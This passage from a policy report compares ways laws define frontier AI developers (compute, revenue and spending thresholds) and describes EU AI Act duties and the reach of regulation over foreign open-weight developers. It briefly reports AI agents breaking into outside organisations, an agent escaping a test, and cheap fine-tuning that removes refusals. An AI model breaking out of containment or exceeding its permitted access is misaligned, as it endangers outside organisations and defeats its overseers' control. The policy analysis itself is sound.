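The first is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that pretraining once took about 99% of the compute, but that by mid-2025 later stages took 10% to 20%, and that many observers expected this share to grow. SB 53 counts the operations in these later stages, but they add more ability per operation than pretraining does, at least in mathematics and programming. The formula above leaves these stages out. If they made up 20% of GLM-5's total, the total would be about 8.6 × 10^24 operations, still below 10^25. They would have to make up almost a third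 for the total to exceed 10^25.

Developers can also use compute when a model answers a question rather than when they train it. OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, performed better the longer it worked on a problem. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming, though Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Compute used at run time does not count toward a training threshold, even if a customer runs hundreds of copies of a small model that divide a task among them.

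Synthetic data is text that one model writes to train another. If a statute does not say whether the computation used to write it counts toward the threshold, the developer can choose. A model needs about two operations per active parameter for each token it writes, so a model with 400 billion active parameters would use about 8 × 10^24 FLOP to write ten trillion tokens. That is more than the whole pretraining of DeepSeek-V3 took, and adding it to GLM-5's figure would put GLM-5 well above 10^25 FLOP.

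Distillation has a similar effect, because the training compute of the model that supplied the answers does not appear in the new developer's total.

Ball and Ramakrishnan say a statute would also have to settle whether a failed run counts twice if the company restarts it from a saved copy, and whether all use of a model that keeps learning after release is also training. States might answer differently, so the same model could be a frontier model in one state but not in another. Companies that know the answers could also design their training to stay just under the threshold.

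Despite these problems, Bommasani and colleagues recommend compute as a cheap first filter to find companies that deserve a closer look, though they advise against using it alone. The biggest developers have kept increasing the size of their training runs, so a compute threshold still finds them. Epoch AI put xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and by late 2026 the leading models were at roughly 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). A threshold is more likely to miss companies that follow a few months behind at a fraction of the cost, including several of the developers without a framework.

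### Regulating the company as a whole

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to companies instead of models. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration and would also accept a test based only on compute spending.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal has two parts that lawmakers could adopt separately: a trigger that determines which companies are covered, and duties that would apply to everything risky a covered company does, not only to particular models. They think AI developers are more like banks than medicines. American law regulates a bank's conduct as a whole because a failure in its procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight, but medicines are approved one product at a time because a pill does not change after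 it leaves the factory.

Some of their examples are hard to address with rules about models. A developer might fail to protect a new training method, letting a foreign government steal it and build its own powerful model. An employee might sabotage the systems that monitor safety. A company might have one model that is good at acting on its own but lacks dangerous biological knowledge, and a weaker model that has it. The two would be dangerous together, even though each could look acceptable when tested separately.

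A spending trigger has practical advantages as well. It exempts start-ups, and a legislator with no technical training can follow it. The list of companies that spend a billion dollars a year on AI changes more slowly than the list of the best models. A developer also knows its budget before it trains anything, so it can tell in advance whether the law will cover it.

Bommasani and colleagues, writing a month earlier, were wary of triggers based on the developer. They noted that DeepSeek had built a highly influential model as a small company, that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were also small by head count, and that tests of company size could bring in large firms from other industries that were only trying out AI. Their warning was about customary measures such as head count, which narrows the disagreement. A threshold based on spending on AI research avoids the last two problems but not the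 first. DeepSeek put the rental cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million. Its total research budget was certainly much larger, but nobody outside the company knows whether it came close to a billion dollars.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that trade-off because they want the few available officials to focus on the five to ten American companies at the frontier. Their threshold makes sense for a law about the newest and least understood risks, but it would be much too high for a law meant to reach every developer whose model could help with a large cyberattack.

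The state laws already combine a focus on the company with a focus on the model, both in deciding who is covered and in the duties they impose. Two of the ten matters in a frontier AI framework, internal governance and the developer's own use of its models, concern the company more than any one model.

### Four hard cases

Suppose four companies each have a model that can carry out serious cyberattacks, and none has published a framework.

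| | Low-cost developer | Laboratory without revenue | Subsidiary | Modifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run (FLOP) | 7 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 10^21, added to another company's 3 × 10^25 |
| Yearly revenue | $50 million | None | $20 million (whole group: $40 billion) | $30 million |
| Yearly AI research spending | $200 million | $1.5 billion | $300 million (whole group: $2 billion) | $10 million |

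The triggers would cover them as follows. The last two rows combine triggers, as SB 53 does for its framework duty and as California's proposed SB 27 would.

| Trigger | Low-cost developer | Laboratory without revenue | Subsidiary | Modifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10^26 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Compute above 10^25 | No | Yes | Yes | Only if the original training counts |
| Revenue above $500 million, with affiliates | No | No | Yes | No |
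| Research spending above $1 billion | No | Yes | Only if group spending counts | No |
| Measured capability | Yes | Yes, if the law covers unreleased models | Yes | Yes |
| SB 53: compute above 10^26 and revenue above $500 million | No | No | Yes | No |
| SB 27: research spending above $1 billion and a model above 10^25 | No | Yes | Only if group spending counts | No |

Only a capability test reliably covers the low-cost developer. Lowering the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would still leave it out. A threshold of 5 × 10^24 would cover it, but would also cover many harmless models, and the next efficient developer could still fall below it.

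The laboratory without revenue resembles Safe Superintelligence, which is raising money to build a very powerful AI before it sells anything. Under SB 53, the laboratory in the example is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must publish a transparency report only when it deploys the model, so it could use a dangerous model in-house for years and publish nothing. The Future of Privacy Forum found a $50 million revenue floor in the draft of the Great American AI Act. That floor would have exempted such a company from all of the draft's frontier duties, however powerful its model. Revenue is a fair measure of whether a company can afford lawyers and auditors, but a laboratory that has raised several billion dollars can afford them without revenue.

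SB 53 can cover a subsidiary because it counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, meaning companies that control it, that it controls, or that have the same owner. Without that rule, any large group could avoid the framework duty by moving its AI laboratory into a separate company. A minority stake does not normally amount to control, so a start-up does not become a large frontier developer just because a rich technology company has invested in it. A spending test needs a similar rule, and Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that the law could treat closely related companies as a single entity.

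Companies that modify an existing model are the hardest to deal with. Training a model with 40 billion active parameters on another billion tokens takes 6 × 40 billion × 1 billion, or 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP. That is about one forty-thousandth of 10^25 FLOP, and it may be enough to stop the model from refusing dangerous requests. SB 53 counts later modifications toward a model's total, but it covers a company only if that company itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 FLOP.

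A threshold based on capability would cover the modifier, but it would also cover every student and hobbyist who adapts the same weights, and few of them could test a model for biological risks. A more practical rule would require the original developer to test a version of its model without safeguards before publishing the weights, as DeepSeek now promises to do. This rule works only if the law covers the original developer.

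### The dispute over 10^25

The choice of threshold became a public argument in October 2026. Politico had obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic was showing to members of Congress, and the company confirmed that the draft was its own (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). The draft would have independent evaluators examine developers and their frontier models, and would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage.

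David Sacks objected to the draft's definition of a frontier model, which starts at 10^25 FLOP. He wrote on X that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill as written "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive again called for federal legislation. EconoTimes reports the argument that the threshold is about a hundredth of the leading models' computing power, and that compliance costs would burden small firms most and so help large ones.

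Sacks is right about the gap, and "eventually" is a fair word. Anthropic has indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took 3.4 × 10^25 operations. At that price per operation, a run of 10^25 operations would have cost roughly $10 million. A well-funded start-up could already afford that, and better chips will make it cheaper.

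The claim about "most of Silicon Valley" is harder to defend. Most AI start-ups build products on other companies' models and never attempt a training run of that size. Whether the law would cover them depends much more on how it treats companies that modify existing models than on whether the threshold is 10^25 or 10^26. A threshold of 10^25 may one day burden harmless start-ups, and it would still miss DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5, two well-known models whose developers had no framework when they released them.

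AI safety advocates also criticized the draft, but from the opposite direction. They complained that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic said it would revise the text, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Their complaint concerned the government's power to block a model, not the definition.

On 7 December 2026, California legislators proposed the same number in AB 1, which would lower SB 53's threshold to 10^25 (Mowshowitz 2026, *RTFB*). The same day, Senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta presented SB 27 (White 2026, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). SB 27 would restrict how the biggest developers use computing power for AI research, and it defines those developers by combining two triggers.

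According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a "very large frontier developer" is one that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past twelve months, counting compute and staff pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. No small start-up spends a billion dollars a year, so the spending test resolves most of Sacks's objection and allows the compute threshold to be low.

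Lifland and colleagues support SB 27 and advised one of its sponsoring organisations, so their criticism of the definition carries some weight. Only research on models above 10^25 counts toward the billion-dollar threshold. If a company spends $1.4 billion in a year and $600 million of that goes on smaller models, only $800 million counts and the law does not apply. As algorithms improve, a company can do more of its research with models below 10^25 with little loss. It could also leave some research to start-ups, which would use its models and fall outside the definition themselves.

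### How many developers each threshold covers

Epoch AI lists 33 models, from twelve developers, that it estimates were trained with 10^25 FLOP or more. The list ends in mid-2025. METR compared the safety frameworks of twelve companies, including six of these developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Its comparison did not cover the other six, which are ByteDance, Huawei, Inflection, Mistral, Saudi Aramco and Z.ai.

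Only two models on the list, Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3, have estimates above 10^26, and both developers had frameworks. On these figures, the threshold in the state laws covered no developer without a framework in mid-2025, while the European one covered six. Epoch AI calls some of its estimates speculative, and another 22 models might have belonged on the list. Training runs have also grown since then, so some of those six developers may now be above 10^26.

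Forecasts about compute thresholds usually count models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how many notable models will exceed them, where "notable" roughly means widely used, highly cited or among the best of their time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* separately forecasts the number of models above 10^25 FLOP.

| Threshold | Earlier count or current estimate | Forecast |
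|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 33 models from 12 developers (mid-2025) | 103 to 306 models by the end of 2028 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 models from 2 developers (mid-2025) | About 30 models by the start of 2027, and 235 by 2030 |
| $1 billion in research spending and a model above 10^25 (SB 27) | About 5 developers | No published forecast |

The estimate for SB 27 comes from Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), which describes the bill's targets as the five fastest-moving laboratories. Lifland and colleagues worry that the real number could be lower.

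The forecasts are very uncertain. Epoch AI's cautious scenario projects 61 models above 10^26 in 2030, and its most expansive projects 528. Estimating the number of developers from the number of models adds more uncertainty. In 2025, developers on the list had between two and three models each above 10^25. If that ratio held, the forecast for 2028 would mean between 40 and 110 developers. The true number is probably lower, because the largest companies release models more often than others do.

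A regulator that can supervise a dozen companies may not be able to supervise a hundred, so any fixed compute threshold will need to change. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold, while SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment, according to the Center for Data Innovation. The centre wants Congress to have federal experts write a definition based on capabilities and keep it up to date.

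Lawmakers could also set the threshold as a fraction of the largest training run so far. In Epoch AI's middle scenario, 11 notable models in 2030 use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, few enough for officials to monitor. The largest runs now use about 10^27 operations, so a tenth would be 10^26, the current threshold in the state laws. But a model does not become safer because a rival has trained a larger one. If the threshold rose with the largest run, a developer like Z.ai could build increasingly dangerous models and remain below it.

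## European duties that apply whether or not a company signs the code

The American state laws miss a developer like Z.ai if it trains capable models with little computing power, and no official can add it to the list of covered developers. The European Union's AI Act also uses a compute threshold, but the European Commission can include a model that falls below it. The Act has no revenue test, so a start-up with one very capable model has the same basic duties as Google. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, but those that refuse to sign it must still comply with the Act.

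### Duties for every model and extra duties for the most capable

The Act covers general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, the office counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Training GLM-5 took almost 70 times that much compute.

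A provider is a company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out what every provider must do:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office on request;
- tell businesses that build on the model what it can and cannot do;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
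- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Providers of free and open-source models with public weights are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. None of the four duties requires a developer to look for severe dangers.

That requirement applies only to models with systemic risk, broadly those whose capabilities match or exceed the most advanced models. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, their providers must also:

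- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, release or use;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

The AI Act's duty to mitigate goes further than California's SB 53. A company can comply with SB 53 by describing a modest approach to risk and then following it. Under the AI Act, a company is in breach if it does nothing about a serious risk, even if it describes that risk accurately. But the Act does not specify how much mitigation is enough, and the Commission has not yet published a decision that would show how much it expects.

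### Notification and designation

The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has the capabilities that create systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. *Article 52* lets the provider argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the model is still classified as a systemic-risk model if the Commission is not persuaded.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Because companies plan their training runs in advance, the Commission can learn of a model months before its launch. California's SB 53 has no equivalent duty.

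If a company doesn't report a model, the Commission can still designate it after learning about it by other means. It can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission says it would consider, for example, test results, the number of users, how easily the model scales and which tools it can use.

The Commission could use this power on GLM-5, but it would have to find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Z.ai could reply that its models are several months behind. The Commission might do better to base its case on impact, since a cheap model that anyone can download may spread further than a stronger one. A provider can ask for a new assessment six months after designation if it has new reasons.

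The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter worry instead that the threshold for systemic-risk duties may soon cover far more than the most advanced models. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they write that they assumed only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They want the Commission to update the threshold, or to make it quick for a provider to contest the presumption.

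### When the duties start

The duties took effect a year before the Commission could enforce them, and providers of older models have longer to comply (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Providers must comply for every model they release from this date |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can demand information, order changes and impose fines |
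| 2 August 2027 | Providers must also comply for models released before August 2025 |

The extra time applies only to models that were on the EU market before August 2025. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which is above the threshold, in July 2024, so it has until August 2027 to make that model comply. Any model of that size that Meta has put on the EU market since August 2025 had to comply from the day of release.

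### What signing the code changes

Independent experts wrote the code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright help providers meet the duties that apply to all of them, and its Safety and Security chapter helps them meet the duties for models with systemic risk.

A company that does not sign the code still has every duty in the Act. Article 55 says that it must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. The US administration complained that the Commission was forcing American companies to sign, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, but the Act lets companies prove compliance without signing.

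According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that doesn't sign the code has to report its safety measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the measures in the code. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office knows less about what the company is doing.

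With signatories, the Commission concentrates on whether they follow the code. Bertuzzi reported that signatories could also expect smaller fines. But signing does not prove compliance with the Act. The Act gives a formal presumption of conformity only to companies that follow European harmonised standards, which are technical standards written at the Commission's request. A signatory can withdraw at any time, but would then have to prove compliance another way.

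### What a signatory writes and sends

Under the Safety and Security chapter, a company must write a "state-of-the-art" safety framework, follow it and keep it up to date. For each main risk, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It must also say which safeguards each tier requires, estimate when its models will reach the next tier, and name who is responsible for what.

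The chapter covers all nine elements that METR counts in published safety policies, including the four that SB 53 does not expressly require. A signatory may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in its tests.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed the code, although each has weakened its voluntary pledge to pause. The code's passage on when to proceed makes no exception for competitors' behaviour. This is less strict than it sounds, because each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and could try to include competitors' behaviour in them, though it must justify those criteria to the AI Office.

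Before launch, the signatory also writes a Model Report. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and what would make that conclusion wrong. It must include all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and outline how the signatory intends to develop the model over the next six months. Small companies may give less detail.

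Suppose a signatory learns on 1 March 2027 that a planned training run will exceed 10^25 FLOP, and it releases the model on 1 September. If it has no framework yet and uses all the time available, its deadlines are as follows:

| Deadline | Step | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2027 | Notify the Commission | AI Act |
| 12 April 2027 | Finish the framework | Code |
| 19 April 2027 | Give the AI Office the unredacted framework | Code |
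| 1 September 2027 | Give the AI Office the Model Report | Code |
| 1 March 2028 | Update the Model Report, unless the model has not changed or another exception applies | Code |
| 1 September 2028 | Review whether the framework is adequate and whether staff have followed it | Code |

A company that does not sign the code would have the same notification deadline as a signatory. It would not have to meet the code's other deadlines, but it would still need to evaluate the model and reduce its risks.

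Signatories also have deadlines for reporting serious incidents, counted from when they learn that their model was involved. They have two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or the environment.

### What a signatory publishes

The code requires much less publication. Under its tenth commitment, a company must publish summaries of its framework and Model Reports, but only if and insofar as publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The company is the first to judge whether it is necessary. It can leave out material that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. It does not have to publish a summary of its framework if all its models are at least as safe as models that have already passed an assessment.

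California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks but allows those frameworks to contain little detail. Signatories to the European code must meet much stricter requirements for what they write, though the public may never see it.

### Meta, xAI and Mistral

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies as signatories of the whole code as of September 2026, and xAI as a signatory of only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list.

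| Company | Code | Public framework in July 2026 | How it shows compliance on systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Not signed | Yes | By other adequate means, such as a gap analysis |
| xAI | Safety and Security chapter only | Yes, but thin | By following the chapter |
| Mistral | Signed in full | None | By following the chapter, if it has a model with systemic risk |

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. It still has to evaluate its most capable models, reduce their risks and report incidents. It can show the AI Office its published framework, but a gap analysis would have to address its pledge to pause, which the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought it had weakened. The code lets a company proceed only when risks are acceptable, so Meta would need to explain what it does instead.

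**xAI** signed only the code's chapter on severe risks, so it has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. The chapter it signed requires it to assign responsibility clearly, which the institute's reviewers found it had not done. Its public framework is also vaguely worded and would be hard to call state of the art. Unless xAI has given the AI Office a better document than the one on its website, it is falling short of what it signed.

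Mistral signed the whole code but had published no framework when the institute checked. It may have given the AI Office a full framework and decided that a public summary was unnecessary, or it may have failed to write one, in breach of the code. It may also have no model that triggers the duty yet, since the Commission lets companies sign the safety chapter even if none of their models poses systemic risk.

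That last possibility depends on figures that Mistral has not made public. Epoch AI estimated that Mistral had trained at least one model above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, but models released before August 2025 have until 2027 to comply. Mistral Large 4, released in October 2026, has a trillion parameters. If it uses the same share of them for each token as DeepSeek-V3 does, about 55 billion are active, and its training would cross 10^25 FLOP after about 30 trillion tokens. That is slightly more than Z.ai used for GLM-5, so Mistral Large 4 could plausibly be above or below the threshold.

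Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, although it may withhold trade secrets. If Mistral Large 4 were on the list, outsiders would know that the AI Office should have a framework for it, but they still could not read the framework.

### A framework that only the regulator can read

The Act requires the Commission to keep what it receives under Article 55 confidential. This has some advantages, because a company will tell a regulator things it would never publish, such as its plans for the next six months or the exact biological tasks its model completed, and some of those details could help an attacker if made public.

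But without published frameworks, outsiders cannot compare companies. METR's count of policy elements and the institute's grades both depend on public documents, so Mistral gets an F whether it has an excellent private framework or none. Outsiders also cannot see when a company weakens its policy. A signatory has to record every change and the reason for it, but it sends that record to the AI Office. When Anthropic and OpenAI loosened their pause pledges, critics noticed because they could compare the old and new versions.

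A framework filed privately with officials is also little use in a deception claim, because customers cannot rely on a promise they have not read. Against such claims, the company has the same legal advantage as one that makes no promises.

How well a private filing protects the public depends on the officials who read it. When a framework is published, a university researcher might still catch a weakness that officials overlook. The experts who led work on the safety chapter recommended that the Commission expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 people just before its powers began.

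The Commission could reduce the problem without publishing secrets. It could announce which companies have filed a framework, or treat a public summary as normally necessary for reducing risk. The public would learn more about Mistral from either step.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The Commission says its "first tool of choice" is the technical compliance dialogue, a private discussion with a provider. If dialogue fails, the Commission can demand information, test a model, order a company to reduce a risk, restrict or recall a model, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. For any large company, that maximum is far more than the American states' $1 million per violation.

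The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained these powers. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler's firm represents providers, so the account comes from a source close to the recipients.

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent theft of their models, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen did not name any of the companies, and said some providers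 got no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. Mistral and Meta did not immediately tell Euractiv whether they had received a request. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one, and can fine the company if it does not answer that.

Public statements became sharper after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations during the summer. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. According to a summary of that article in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*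 (2026), the AI Office had asked the companies for information after finding the documents they volunteered insufficient.

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before it puts them on the market, so a company could argue that an agent that escapes from a test is still a research model. The European Commission could answer that Article 55 expressly mentions risks from a model's development. It also takes a broad view of when a model is on the market, which, according to the *General FAQ* on its guidelines, includes internal use that is essential for providing a product or service to others.

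If the Act does not cover a model until launch, a developer without a framework could train a dangerous model and experiment with it for months before having to reduce any risk. The duty to notify would still apply, because it can arise as soon as a company knows that its model will cross the threshold.

By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any fine, recall or finding of breach against a provider under these rules. It had not named Mistral or any other developer without a published framework as the target of an investigation. Companies may have changed their practices privately, but there is no public evidence of it.

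European rules may have influenced DeepSeek, which has not signed the code. DeepSeek describes its December policy as covering systemic risk, the AI Act's term. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists almost the same risks as the policy, plus threats to fundamental rights. Both include harmful manipulation, which is not in the American states' definition of catastrophic risk. But Google DeepMind's framework also covers manipulation, so DeepSeek may have borrowed from a competitor instead.

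## Foreign developers and models whose weights anyone can download

DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou and Z.ai in Beijing. Neither needs an office in the EU or California to reach users there, because anyone with an internet connection can download their models' weights. A government that wants such companies to test their models needs a law that covers foreign developers and a way to enforce it. The EU's AI Act clearly covers them and California's SB 53 may not, but neither the EU nor California could easily collect a fine from a company that keeps all its money and staff in China.

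### What connects a foreign developer to a regulator

The AI Act applies to a provider anywhere in the world that places a general-purpose model on the EU market. A company does this when it first makes the model available there in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) lists examples from the European Commission's guidelines, including a mobile app, a cloud service and a public repository. The repository can be run by another company. A Chinese laboratory that uploads weights to Hugging Face, a hosting site for open models, has therefore probably entered the EU market even if it sells nothing in Europe. It could argue that the release was research and not a commercial activity, but that would be hard to maintain if it also sells access to the model. The Commission accepts that its guidelines don't bind the courts.

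A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there. Under Article 54, the representative checks that the provider has met its duties, keeps the technical documentation for ten years and answers the AI Office's requests. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. This gives the AI Office someone in the EU to question, although fines under these rules fall on the provider, not the representative.

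Providers of free and open-source models don't need a representative unless the model poses systemic risk. The Commission reads this exemption narrowly. According to Freshfields, a licence that requires payment above a certain number of users does not qualify. Some Chinese developers may therefore lose the exemption, since new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). A developer that adds such a term would probably need a representative and technical documentation even for a model trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP.

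New York's RAISE Act will apply only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York", according to IRMI's summary. This limit concerns the model, not the company, so if a Manhattan bank runs a Chinese frontier model on its own servers, the model operates in New York even if its developer has never done business there. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that this limit could help the act survive a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that restricts how far a state can burden trade beyond its borders.

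SB 53 has no such clause, as DLA Piper (2025) observed. It defines a frontier developer by how much computing power the company used, regardless of where. Read literally, it covers a laboratory in China with no users in California. Courts are unlikely to read it that broadly, because they presume that California's legislature did not mean to regulate conduct outside the state unless it made that clear.

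California can still impose rules that affect outsiders. In 2023 the US Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although nearly all the farms were in other states. But that ban applied to sales inside California. SB 53's duty to publish a transparency report is similar because it applies when a developer deploys a model, which includes making it available for others to use, modify or copy. If some of them are in California, part of the conduct arguably takes place there. The duty to write a framework depends only on training and revenue, so a Chinese developer would have a better argument against it.

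A court would also need personal jurisdiction (power over the defendant), which usually requires that the company deliberately did business in the state. Paying customers in California would be good evidence of that, and a free download from someone else's website would be weaker.

### A Chinese model in an American product

Suppose a laboratory in Shanghai has $600 million in annual revenue, no safety framework, and no staff or assets outside China. In February 2027 it uploads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP to an American hosting site, under a licence that lets anyone use it for free. A company in San Francisco adapts the weights slightly, runs them on American servers and sells them as a customer-service assistant to hotels in California, New York and Germany.

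| | The laboratory | The American company |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Notify the Commission, appoint a representative, evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Tell users that they are dealing with an AI system |
| California | Publish a framework and a transparency report, if SB 53 covers conduct in China | No duty under SB 53 |
| New York | Publish a detailed framework and a transparency report, and probably file a disclosure statement | No duty under the RAISE Act |

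The American company has no duties under the two state laws because it has not trained a frontier model. In the EU it is the provider of the assistant but not of the model, because its changes to the model are far too small. The duty to tell users took effect in August 2026 and also covers companies outside the EU, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

The laboratory could change this by adding a sentence to its licence that clearly excludes use in the EU. If a developer does this and another company still builds the model into a product and sells it there, the Commission treats that other company as the model's provider. The San Francisco company would then have to evaluate a model it did not train and document training data it has never seen. The Chinese technology company Tencent has already excluded the EU, the UK and South Korea from its licences for several Hunyuan models. Such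 a term protects the developer and gives customers a reason to ask for safety documents or choose another model.

If the laboratory had used 3 × 10^25 FLOP instead, neither state law would apply, but its European duties would be the same. If it had used 7 × 10^24 FLOP, about as much as Z.ai used for GLM-5, EU law would require only a copyright policy and a summary of its training data, unless the Commission designated the model.

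### When the developer ignores its duties

The Commission could fine the laboratory up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026). For a developer with $50 million in revenue, 3% is only $1.5 million, so the €15 million limit would apply, making the maximum fine more than ten times as large. But courts generally refuse to enforce another country's fines, so the Commission would have to find assets or income that the developer has in Europe. California's attorney general would have the same difficulty.

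Foreign developers differ a great deal in how easily the law can reach them. Mistral is a French company and cannot avoid European law. Alibaba's shares trade in New York, and it runs data centres in Germany and the United States, so it has a lot to lose by ignoring an order. A small laboratory that gives away its model weights and earns its money in China has much less to lose.

Privacy law offers a precedent. In January 2025 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected. According to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026), the company replied that it had not entered the Italian market, had removed its app from Italian app stores and was not subject to the EU's privacy regulation. The Garante found that Italians could still use the website, and on 30 January it barred DeepSeek from processing their data. DeepSeek appointed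 an EU representative only in late May. A year later the ban was still in force.

In South Korea, DeepSeek fixed the problems and resumed service within ten weeks. Christakis and Raj attribute the contrast with Italy partly to the Korean privacy authority's record of tough enforcement and partly to commercial incentives. DeepSeek can do without the Italian market because it is growing quickly elsewhere. The two also find that regulation kept its market share low in the West, while its downloads worldwide rose by 960% in the nine months after it released its R1 model.

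These orders concerned a chatbot that DeepSeek runs itself. They did not affect R1's weights, which other companies could keep running on their own servers. A recall under the AI Act would have the same limit, because the developer could comply by deleting its upload and every existing copy would still work. The Commission's powers are therefore most useful before release, when it may already know of the model because developers must notify it of large training runs.

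The AI Office was at least monitoring DeepSeek closely over the risks of surveillance, military use and misuse by criminals, according to an internal document cited in MLex's *China's DeepSeek faces EU AI Office regulatory scrutiny across range of risks*. Officials can do such monitoring without the developer's cooperation, because they can download the weights and test them.

### Acting through hosts, cloud companies and customers

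A regulator that cannot reach the developer can put duties on companies it can reach. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act does this.

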